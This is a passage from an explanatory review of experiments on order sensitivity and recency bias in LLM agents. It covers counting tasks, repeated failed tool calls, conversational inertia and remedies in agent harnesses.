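Another test from the same month had a very different result. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short items in one prompt and asked which of two labels was more common. In one task, every item contained the word "java", and the model had to decide whether more of them referred to the island or the programming language. One label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900.

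The items were easy to classify individually, and two models had each classified all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues calculate that even a model that classified only 90% of items correctly, with independent errors, would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of naming the wrong majority.

The experiment used seven orders of the same items, including ones with the majority first, last and in the middle. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst order, and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy was generally highest with the majority first, and more than half of the models plotted did worst with it in the middle.

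The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because a model's accuracy for each order and each sample of items comes from at most ten runs, and two models ran out of output space in about nine runs out of ten. The effect itself is well supported by a follow-up on two tasks, in which Chen and colleagues reshuffled the items within each block fifty times. Qwen3-4B was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came in the middle or last.

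### Why the two tests disagree

When one document contains the answer, a model can ignore the others once it has found that document. In the counting task, every item matters, so a model that stops early has counted only a sample of the items. If the items are sorted by label, that sample is badly skewed.

The reasoning of several models shows this. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start and typically stopped within the first 200. In one run, gpt-oss-120b went through a block of 550 people's names, identified the start of the place names, and treated all 1,450 remaining items as places. It never mentioned the second block of people's names at the end.

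Much of this apparent primacy bias may come from the model skipping items. It is hard to tell how much, because a written record can leave out items that the model did process. Skipped items probably don't explain all of it, because putting the majority first still gave an advantage with only 100 items, when the records mentioned nearly all of them.

The scoring also makes the effect look larger. Each answer is scored as either right or wrong, and giving one block modestly more weight can reverse the answer when the true margin is 1,100 to 900. A 90-point gap in accuracy therefore does not mean that the models gave early items 90% more weight.

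An agent may face either task. Finding the log line about the default currency in the billing incident is like finding one document. Judging from forty test runs whether a failure is intermittent is more like counting, and a small gap between orderings on a document test gives little reassurance that order won't affect that judgment.

### Order sensitivity without recency bias

A model is order-sensitive if its answer changes when the order of the prompt changes. The flip rate measures how often this happens, but not whether the model favours later information. To support a claim of recency bias, a test has to show that moving a piece of information towards the end of the prompt makes the model rely on it more.

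The direction of the effect can differ between models and even between similar questions. Wang and colleagues found that, averaged over ten audio tasks, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was most accurate when the correct recording came first, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was least accurate there. With the correct recording first rather than elsewhere, Gemini was 12.3 points less accurate at finding the longest recording but 15.0 points more accurate at finding the shortest. The gap between positions was 24.4 points for the longest-recording questions and 18.1 for the shortest-recording ones, but only 10.8 when the researchers pooled them.

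A small average gap can therefore result from two large effects that cancel out. Reporting accuracy at every position, separately for each kind of question, is safer. The same applies to tests of whether order affects how well models locate bugs. Tests that reorder an agent's history have a further difficulty, because the order of events carries meaning.

### Reducing the effect for a fixed prompt

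Unstable choices matter more when a model makes several in a row. Liu, Go and colleagues tested ten decision models, which are language models that pick an option in a single pass. Developers can use them to choose an agent's next tool call. At the first step of web tasks, the most robust model's worst-case success was 88.8% of its average success. By the fifth step, it was only 53.8%.

Asking for reasoning before the answer is the simplest remedy. Adding "Let's think step by step" to English multiple-choice questions cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap between prompt orders from 15.3 points to 5.1, but left GPT-5.2's unchanged at 3.6. Instructions help less when the model has many items to process. Chen and colleagues told three models to process every item, suggested counting in batches, and had the models write their own instructions, but gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. Raising one model's output limit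 from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens nearly eliminated unfinished answers, but its gap fell only from about 62 points to 50. A program that classifies each item separately and adds up the results would not depend on order in this way.

Averaging over orders works more predictably. The model answers the same question under several orders, and the program averages the probabilities or takes a vote. Liu, Go and colleagues tried this on a decision model of their own with 1.7 billion parameters:

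| Orders averaged | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 points |
| 2 | 7.0 points |
| 4 | 5.0 points |
| 8 | 3.5 points |

Each extra order requires another run. With eight orders, the model could process only about 9 questions per second on one of the tests, down from about 42. For an agent, reordering also loses the saving from reusing an unchanged prefix. The gain in accuracy can be small, because averaging mainly makes answers consistent. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) found that voting raised a small decision model's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% at 4.1 times the computation. The model changed its answer on 54% of the third of questions where it was least confident and 8% of the third where it was most confident, so reordering only the doubtful cases may be enough.

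Correcting for a fixed preference takes much less computation, but it works only if the preference is fixed. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", found that GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, and rescaled its answers to make each one equally likely for this empty input. Their method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. When Liu, Go and colleagues applied a later correction of this type to positions, the accuracy drop grew from 10.4 points to 12.5. They attribute this partly to noisy estimates on small datasets and suggest that most of their model's order sensitivity was specific to each question, which no single correction can remove.

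Evidence on training with shuffled options is mixed. Khan and Logesh L reduced their model's flip rate from 25.8% to 7.2%, but training on the same examples without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. Liu, Go and colleagues reduced the accuracy drop by less than a point, and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell as training went on. Their starting model had already trained on data with correct answers spread evenly across positions, which may have left less for shuffling to fix.

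Changing the attention mask can remove the effect of order. In tree attention, each option can attend to the question but not to the other options, and all options start from the same position number, so the model has no information about their order. Liu, Go and colleagues trained a model this way, and the accuracy drop from reordering fell to zero while average accuracy stayed at 67.9%. The method suits a list of tools or candidate files, but not a whole transcript, because an agent needs to know whether a test ran before or after an edit.

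## Testing whether a working agent over-weights its latest turn

The tests in the previous section shuffled material whose order had no meaning, but an agent's history records the order of events. Suppose a test fails, the agent edits the code, and the test then passes. Moving the failure to the end would make it look as if the edit broke the program, and the agent would be right to respond differently.

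Later calls also depend on earlier results. An agent learns from a directory listing which files it can open, so a shuffled transcript may show it opening a file it could not have known about. If the model then behaves oddly, the cause may be this inconsistency rather than the position of the messages.

### Fair changes to an agent's history

One fair test is to swap the order of two tool calls that do not affect each other, keeping each call with its result. In the billing incident, the agent edited the invoice formatter after a failed assertion about the currency. A tester could swap the billing job and the test run, after checking that neither changes anything the other reads. The tester would then run the agent many times from each version and count how often it edits the formatter first.

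Suppose it does so in 80% of runs when the assertion comes last and in 60% when the log comes last. (These figures are invented.) In log-odds, that is 1.39 and 0.41 nats. If c is the pull of the messages' content and r is the pull of position, then

c + r = 1.39

c − r = 0.41

This gives c = 0.90 and r = 0.49. Without a position effect, the agent would still edit the formatter 71% of the time, so its main problem would be mistaking the symptom for the root cause. The swap measures only the net preference for later over earlier material, so a model that favoured the beginning and the end equally would have r = 0. To detect that pattern, the tester also needs versions with one of the messages in the middle.

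The tester can also present a timestamped log either oldest first or newest first, since the timestamps preserve the order of events both ways. Models have probably seen few newest-first logs, so the tester should ask the model which of two events happened first, to check that it reads the reversed log correctly.

In a third test, the harness saves the transcript and files at one point, then starts several runs from that state. Some runs receive a different last message, and others should repeat the original to show how much the next action varies by chance. The test measures how strongly the last message affects the agent, but it isolates the effect of position only if another run puts the same text earlier in the transcript.

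### Repeated choices

The clearest reports of over-weighting come from a simple game. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, and compared their choices with those of 110 people. After each choice, the player saw the payoffs of both options. Players weren't told that the odds stayed the same throughout, which made an outcome from round 3 as informative as one from round 99.

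The game had four versions. In one, each round paid either 9 for B and nothing for A, or 6 for A and nothing for B, with equal probability. Always choosing B earns 4.5 points a round on average. Choosing whichever option paid more last time earns only 3.75, because one round's result does not predict the next. The table shows how often players' choices matched this last-outcome rule.

| Player | This version | Average of all four |
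|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ordinary chat | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini, full history in every prompt | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary chat | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, full history in every prompt | 87% | 82% |
| People | 58% | 67% |

The averages are less informative than they look, because a player can match the last-outcome rule without looking at any results. In another version, A always paid nothing, while B paid 1 in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest. A player who always chose B would match the rule about 90% of the time.

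Choices made after a loss of 10 are better evidence. The models rarely chose B in the next round but had mostly returned to it by the round after. People were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and then became more cautious again, so their choices reflected a longer stretch of the game.

The experiment supports the claim that the models over-weight the latest outcome, but it does not separate the effect of recency from the effect of position. In the chat version, the newest outcome was also the last one in the text, and Horowitz and Plonsky did not reorder the record. Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single character, which left no room to work out an average. The result may not carry over to newer models that reason before they act.

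### Tasks revealed over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average scores were 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the pieces were all in one message, models kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The researchers also discarded instructions that became much harder when they shuffled the pieces after the first.

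Much of this drop in accuracy seems to come from older material in the conversation, and a drop alone is not evidence of recency bias. On coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction, which suggests that models kept parts of earlier attempts they should have discarded.

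The evidence about the last turn comes from only one task, in which models updated a summary as new documents arrived. After two turns, they cited documents from both turns about equally. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turns 2 and 3. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than those from the middle turns. This looks more like a preference for the first and last turns than the over-adjustment to the last turn that Laban and colleagues describe. Each turn introduced different documents, so the citation counts isolate the effect of position only if the useful documents were spread evenly across turns. All 15 models neglected the middle turns to some degree, though stronger models usually did so less.

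Another of their experiments suggests that position cannot explain the whole loss. A final message that repeated all the pieces raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the average was 90.9 when the same pieces were given in a fresh conversation. The last message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, probably including the model's own attempts.

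*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) labelled each earlier turn with a relevance score that included a bonus for the middle of the conversation. This gave better results than the plain conversation in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. However, the method also presents the labelled history again at the final turn and sometimes adds a second call to check the answer, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

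In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of a model's own replies more directly. They took finished conversations of the same kind, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's recorded messages. Replacing all the earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset they had chosen in advance, padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so the shorter history does not explain the gain there.

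They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure exaggerates the effect, because each conversation got about six attempts and a failed conversation may succeed on a second try by chance. If an unchanged replay succeeded 10% of the time, at least one of six replays would succeed in nearly half of the failed conversations. Li and colleagues ran unchanged replays for some of the Qwen3-14B conversations and found that replacing a reply still helped more than regenerating the answer. Across their five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, a high score on complete instructions did not predict a small loss when the instruction came in pieces.

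This design isolates the effect of a reply's content at any position, but not the effect of the position itself. For agents with tools, the harness would also have to rerun the later calls. A user's old messages can usually be replayed, but an old test result may be false once the agent has made a different edit.

### A fresh request for a finished step

An agent may also take the latest message too literally. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a plan with steps such as selecting a vendor. A simulated user then asked for the steps over 44 turns. Twice, the user asked again for a step the agent had already completed. The instructions required the agent to confirm that such a step was done unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat.

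An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes at all. With nothing but the transcript to keep track of the work, the success rates were low:

| Model | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | 80% | 63% |

Repeating a finished step was the most common error. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoided it when using reasoning and told to do each step only once, succeeding in all 32 episodes. Without that instruction, it succeeded in 16. With reasoning off, it succeeded in 11 episodes with the instruction and 4 without it.

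Zhang and colleagues then froze the history at each repeated request, changed one thing, and sampled eight replies. The agent carried out a step by writing a line with a reference number in the text version and by making a tool call in the other. The table shows the share of replies that repeated the finished step.

| What changed | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, tools | Qwen3.6-35B, text | Qwen3.6-35B, tools |
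|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
| Accurate checklist added to the last message | 10% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| Same checklist in the system prompt | 21% | 9% | 48% | 2% |
| Order not to redo the step, in the last message | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Same order in the system prompt | 9% | 4% | 53% | 2% |
| Agent's earlier record of the step erased | 79% | 13% | 91% | 3% |

The larger model usually failed to check whether the step was still needed. In 42 of its 52 repeats in one run of the text version, it never mentioned that the step was already done. It checked that the earlier steps were complete and went ahead, as if the request were new.

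The checklist comes closest to a test of position. It halved the larger model's errors when placed at the end of the transcript but had no effect at the start. However, moving it to the start also moved it from a user message to the system prompt, and models may treat the two differently. The last row shows that old material also had a strong effect. In the text version, the larger model's own record of the finished step prevented most repeats.

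The smaller model's text results exaggerate the problem. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it first wrote that the step was already done and then added the reference line anyway. With real tool calls, it almost never repeated a step.

### Search agents and the first result

Search agents show the opposite preference. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, invented questions about fictional people and events and wrote short documents about them. An agent's first search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Paired runs differed only in whether the right or the wrong document came first. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

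Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The effect was statistically clear in nine of the ten models, and missing responses make the tenth, Claude Fable 5, hard to judge. Larger models were not safer, with increases of 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 15 for the smaller Sonnet 5, and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the difference between models comes from how often they decline to choose. GLM-5 had the smallest increase but declined in 89% of runs, while Opus 5 declined in only 3%.

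This experiment isolates the effect of a document's position in the search results, which can change both which documents a model opens and how much weight it gives them. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those. It was wrong in 43% of the other 142, so order affected it mainly by determining what it read. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them, so it seems to have given the first result too much weight even after reading the other. Models may have learned to favor the first result because search engines normally put the best match first, which usually makes this a sensible habit.

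Order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models when the prompt contained all the evidence from the start. This fits the small gaps newer models showed in the previous section's document tests. The comparison is not clean, because these models also received full texts instead of short extracts and did not have to ration their tool calls.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether a history of failed searches keeps an agent on the wrong track. They inserted either ten invented search steps that led nowhere or ten neutral steps of about the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive search in 87% of runs after the neutral steps and 23.5% after the failed ones. Seven other models switched less often after the failed steps than after the neutral ones, by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and one showed no difference. Because the two histories were about the same length, distraction by a long history does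 not explain the gap. The test does not separate recency from repetition, since the failed steps were both numerous and recent.

### Distance from the edit

If agents strongly favoured recent text, a fact should become less useful as more text separates it from the point where the agent needs it. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues tested this in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), as part of a study of "coherence debt", the number of facts that an edit requires but the model neither has in its context nor remembers from training.

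The test prompt contained a secret value, followed by irrelevant filler and then an instruction that required the value. Only the amount of filler changed. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet solved all 24 tasks at every distance up to 128,000 characters, and none when the value was missing. DeepSeek and Qwen models without tools also solved every task at every distance, up to 200,000 characters.

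This isolates distance well, but the task was too easy to reveal a small effect. With 24 successes out of 24, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. For Qwen, with 192 out of 192, the limit is below 2%. A harder version required arithmetic on the value, and Qwen's success rate fell to between 8% and 19%. It still didn't decline steadily with distance, and it was highest with 32,000 characters of filler.

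In a longer test, Mohammadi and colleagues stated sixteen programming rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks. In all seven runs, the agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, though it had accumulated roughly 140,000 tokens by then. An agent that mostly ignored old text could not have done this. The study used several model families but did not vary model size in this test, so it does not show whether smaller models would do worse.

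Neither experiment included a later message that contradicted the early fact. A model may find an old fact when nothing contradicts it but still let a new error message override it. In a separate experiment, a written coding standard contradicted the existing code, and agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it required worse code. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this could be due to the standard's authority, its form or the order in which the agent read the two sources.

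### A few recent turns or many old ones

An agent that has just seen five failures may react to how recent they are or to how many there are. In the main experiment of *AMEL*, twelve models judged an item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges in which most answers were the same. Their judgements shifted by a similar amount at every length. This is evidence against a bias that grows steadily with the number of exchanges, but not against recency bias, which would predict the same result because the last five exchanges were mostly one-sided at every length.

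The placement test described earlier was meant to settle the matter, but its five one-sided exchanges may have added almost nothing to the bias score, in which case moving them could not have made a difference. The score stayed close to −0.38 wherever they stood among 45 other judgements, which were evenly split between "yes" and "no". On the same code-review items, a control in the same paper with fifty evenly split judgements and no one-sided block gave scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B, an average of about −0.38.

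The direction of the shift is also unclear. The paper defines a positive score as a move towards the majority answer in the conversation, yet it interprets negative scores after mostly "no" answers as moves towards "no". The history as a whole may affect larger models less, since the standardised effect was −0.17 for GPT-5.2 and −0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano. But the placement test included only the two small models. A better placement test would fill the other 45 exchanges with factual questions, since fifty factual questions shifted GPT-4.1 Nano by only −0.05 and Llama by −0.18.

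## When an agent repeats the call that just failed

Agents sometimes respond to a failed call by sending it again. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a run in which Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, had to create a directory and some files. The model left out the final closing brace of a tool call, and the harness returned an error saying the call was not valid JSON, the required format. The model kept trying until it ran out of steps. Halfway through, it switched to a different tool and left out the same brace. It succeeded in the other 29 runs of this task.

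Recency bias does not obviously explain why an agent repeats a failed call, since the newest message is evidence against repeating it. But the failed call comes just before that message, so a preference for recent text could also lead the agent to copy the call.

Repeating a call can be the right response, for example after a dropped connection. The experiments described first use only calls that would fail again.

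### Corrective gain

Gumaan measured whether recording a failure makes a model less likely to write the same action again. The measure is called the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here a is the failed action, o is the error message, C is the transcript before the attempt, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. The record made a repeat less likely if G is positive and more likely if G is negative.

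The record adds both the text of the call and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also paired each call with a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without reporting a result. The gain then splits into two parts:

−G = Δcopy + Δsem

Δcopy is the change in log-probability when the call and the neutral reply are added to the transcript. Δsem is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply.

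Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 0.1% chance of writing a certain call. The chance rises to 30% if the transcript already contains the call followed by a neutral reply, and to 20% if an error message replaces the neutral reply. Δcopy is then 5.7 nats, Δsem is −0.4, and G is −5.3. The error message lowers the chance of the call, but by much less than the call's presence in the transcript raises it.

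The main experiment used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took correct calls and broke them in fixed ways, such as dropping a required argument or writing a date in words, so that every model was tested on the same kinds of failure. The larger models' own mistakes would have been rarer and harder than the smaller models'. Gumaan gave the models each call and recorded the probability they assigned to it, without having them generate any text.

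| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

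The gain was negative for every model, with a mean of −17.4 nats. The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the total probability of that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, it rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The last column shows how often the model would have reproduced the failed call exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Before the failure, no model would have done so.

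A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, which is possible only because any particular string of tokens starts out very improbable. A large negative gain therefore need not produce a loop. Qwen3-0.6B had the second most negative gain but would never have repeated the failed call exactly. Almost all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family.

The presence of the call accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. The error message added 2.8 nats when it should have subtracted some, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but only by 4.3 nats.

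Gumaan repeated the experiment with three of the models on short Python programs, each with one deliberate mistake, using the interpreter's output as feedback. The error output pushed the models slightly away from the failed code, but the presence of the code pushed them toward it far more strongly. The gain per token of the action was about −1 nat in both experiments.

### The control for recency

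To test recency, Gumaan moved the failed step before the successful ones, so that it was no longer the latest item in the transcript. This made the failed call only 0.88 nats less likely, averaged over two models. Gumaan describes the reduction as about 3% of the total, but the paper's tables give about 5%, whether it is compared with the mean for all six models or with these two models' mean of 18.9 nats.

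This is good evidence that coming last was not the main reason the models repeated the call. However, the tasks took only two to four calls, so the control could move the failed step back by at most three places. It also moved the error message along with the call, so it does not show how position affects each separately.

The number of copies of the failed call mattered more than their position. A repeat was 3.3 nats more likely after two failures of the same call than after one, and 4.0 nats more likely after three. When the transcript recorded the failure of a different wrong call, the call under test was 13.7 nats less likely than in the standard transcript, so most of the effect depends on the particular string.

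### Remedies when the agent chooses its own actions

If the string is the problem, removing or blocking it should work better than explaining the failure. Gumaan tested this by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task.

The first remedy was an instruction not to repeat a failed call. The second replaced the call and its error with a short description that named the tool and the kind of mistake without quoting the call. The third deleted the failed step. The fourth left the transcript unchanged and blocked the call at the decoder, the part of the program that picks each token. Once the model had written all but the last token of a failed call, the decoder blocked that last token. Blocking the first token would also have blocked the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

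| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier one exactly | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Block at the decoder | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition because it restores the transcript that preceded the failed call, and under greedy decoding the same transcript produces the same call. If an agent makes the same mistake five times, four of its five failures are repeats, which is the 80% in the table. Choosing tokens with some randomness would give the agent a chance of writing something else.

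Gumaan concludes that the transcript after a failure must differ from the one before it, and that the difference must not be the failed action itself. The description meets both conditions. In the experiment without free choice, the description removed 76% of the effect on tool calls, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well. In the free runs, the description's reduction in exact repeats could be due to chance, while the block's reduction was statistically significant.

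The instruction barely changed the probability of repeating a given failed call (+0.07 nats). Gumaan writes in the summary that it increased exact repetition in the free runs, but the table shows a fall from 31% to 24%, which could be due to chance. The instruction also raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, a statistically clear difference that Gumaan has no explanation for.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. The model solved 10 tasks with the block, the same as with the standard transcript, and 8 with the description. In one blocked run, it kept the same wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In 18% of its actions, the model also wrote prose where the harness needed a call, and changing the record of a failure cannot fix that. These results come from one very small model, so they are weak evidence about which remedy a developer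 should choose for a larger one.

### What changes with larger models

Within each model family, the larger models had a less negative gain. A straight line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rightly does not treat it as a prediction.

Larger models can also make the opposite mistake and fail to repeat a call when they should. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the errors were temporary, such as a dropped connection, and the right response was to send the same call again. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the six models between 7 and 35 billion parameters resent the call in at most 37% of these cases, and one of the five never did. A general rule against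 repeating calls would make this mistake more common.

Woo and colleagues also found a problem with removing the failed call. In one version, they replaced the call and its error with a note stating what had failed and what to do next. Llama models then had severe trouble stopping when they should have, which is when the agent cannot fix an error, such as a missing permission. Keeping the failed call and adding the same note in a new user turn avoided this. The note repeated the call's arguments, so it differed from Gumaan's description, but the result is a reason to test any such change on the model that will use it.

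A developer can run a simple version of Gumaan's test even if the provider does not reveal token probabilities. Suppose the agent in the billing incident edits the invoice formatter and the test fails again. The developer can save the transcript and files at that point and sample the next action fifty times, then replace the edit in the transcript with a description of it and sample fifty more. If the agent repeats the edit much less often in the second set, the text of the edit was probably causing the repeats. If it repeats the edit equally often, it is probably reaching the same wrong diagnosis each time.

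### Conversational inertia

A model may also imitate its earlier replies when none of them has failed. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call this conversational inertia. They found that when a model writes a token, it pays unusually high attention to tokens around the same position in its earlier replies. As the history grew, the model paid more and more attention to its earlier replies and about the same amount to the user's messages.

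They then compared ways of shortening the history on eight tasks, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping. One harness kept only the last six rounds. Another let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Cut back at twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
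| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Old material seems to have influenced these agents too much, since removing it would have made little difference if they had mostly ignored it. But removing it can also hurt performance. GPT-4o mini did best with the full history on the household and shopping tasks.

Deletion helped here, although it had made repetition worse in Gumaan's runs. One difference is that Wan and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness, partly to avoid deterministic loops. Their harnesses also removed whole stretches of history, including successes, so deletion did not return the agent to the moment before a failed call.

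The experiment does not show that imitation caused the lower scores with a full history. Cutting the history removes the user's messages as well as the model's replies, and shorter inputs may be easier in general. Wan and colleagues provide some further evidence for imitation by fine-tuning models to prefer actions they had chosen with a short history over actions they had chosen with a long one. The fine-tuning reduced attention to matching positions by more than 10%. With the history cut back at twelve rounds, it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

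### Failed turns compared with neutral ones

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the effect of failed actions in an agent's history from that of the history's length. They tested Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failures made up at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs, so this comparison alone does not show that the failures in the history did harm.

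The researchers therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and copied them. Some copies received one to three failed turns that left the simulated house unchanged, and others received neutral turns of the same length. All copies had the same number of actions left. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, for runs paused a quarter of the way through.

| Turns inserted | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Difference |
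|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

The content of the failures did some harm, but when three turns were inserted, about two-thirds of the loss came from the extra text alone. The results were similar for runs paused halfway. The inserted turns were always the most recent ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the failures from the effect of their position.

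Deleting one existing failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. These results come from different sets of runs, so they do not show how the benefit grows with the number of turns deleted. Wang, An and colleagues deleted failures only once, at the pause, so if the agent then made the same mistake, the new failure stayed in the transcript. Gumaan's harness deleted every failure and could return the agent to the same point repeatedly.

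Another approach is to train the agent to make fewer invalid calls. When Wang, An and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for valid actions as well as finished tasks, its success rate was 41.2%, compared with 31.2% when they rewarded only finished tasks. Failures made up 2.8% of its history instead of 8.7%.

For larger models, the paper only compares runs with and without errors. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without errors and 33.3% of runs with errors, but harder tasks could explain some or all of that gap.

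Other work suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a long running sum to study self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect, but Gemma 3 12B performed better when shown fewer past turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the experiments, reports that the effect did not depend on size in Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning would therefore be a better first thing to try than a larger model, at least for simple arithmetic.

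### A model's own earlier words

When Li, Li and colleagues replayed conversations with "Acknowledged" in place of the model's earlier replies, scores rose slightly on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Scores on function-calling tasks rose by 0.223 on a scale from 0 to 1, with all five models improving, while scores on coding tasks fell by 0.133. A model that is revising a program often needs to see what it has already written.

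These replays are also evidence against a simple recency rule. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, the effect had almost no correlation with how far that reply was from the final request (−0.005). A harness that removed only the latest replies, or only the oldest, would therefore often remove the wrong ones.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the problem in real conversations. In one example, a user got code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP. A judge model found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 responses.

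For the three most common kinds of carry-over, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses. The judge no longer found the problem in any of the 96 cases. This is weaker evidence against length as the main cause than it seems, because a model cannot carry over an error that is no longer in the conversation, and some cases might also have disappeared if the responses had been regenerated with the original history.

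In ordinary chats, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to responses as good as or better than those with the full history. Over a third of the requests in these chats were self-contained. An agent depends more on its past actions, so its performance may suffer more when a harness shortens the record of them.

### When the agent has to find another way

An agent can avoid repeating a failed call and still fail to recover. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery with 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The harness disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned a clear message that the function was unavailable and the agent should try another.

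| Model | Accuracy without failures | Accuracy with failures | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
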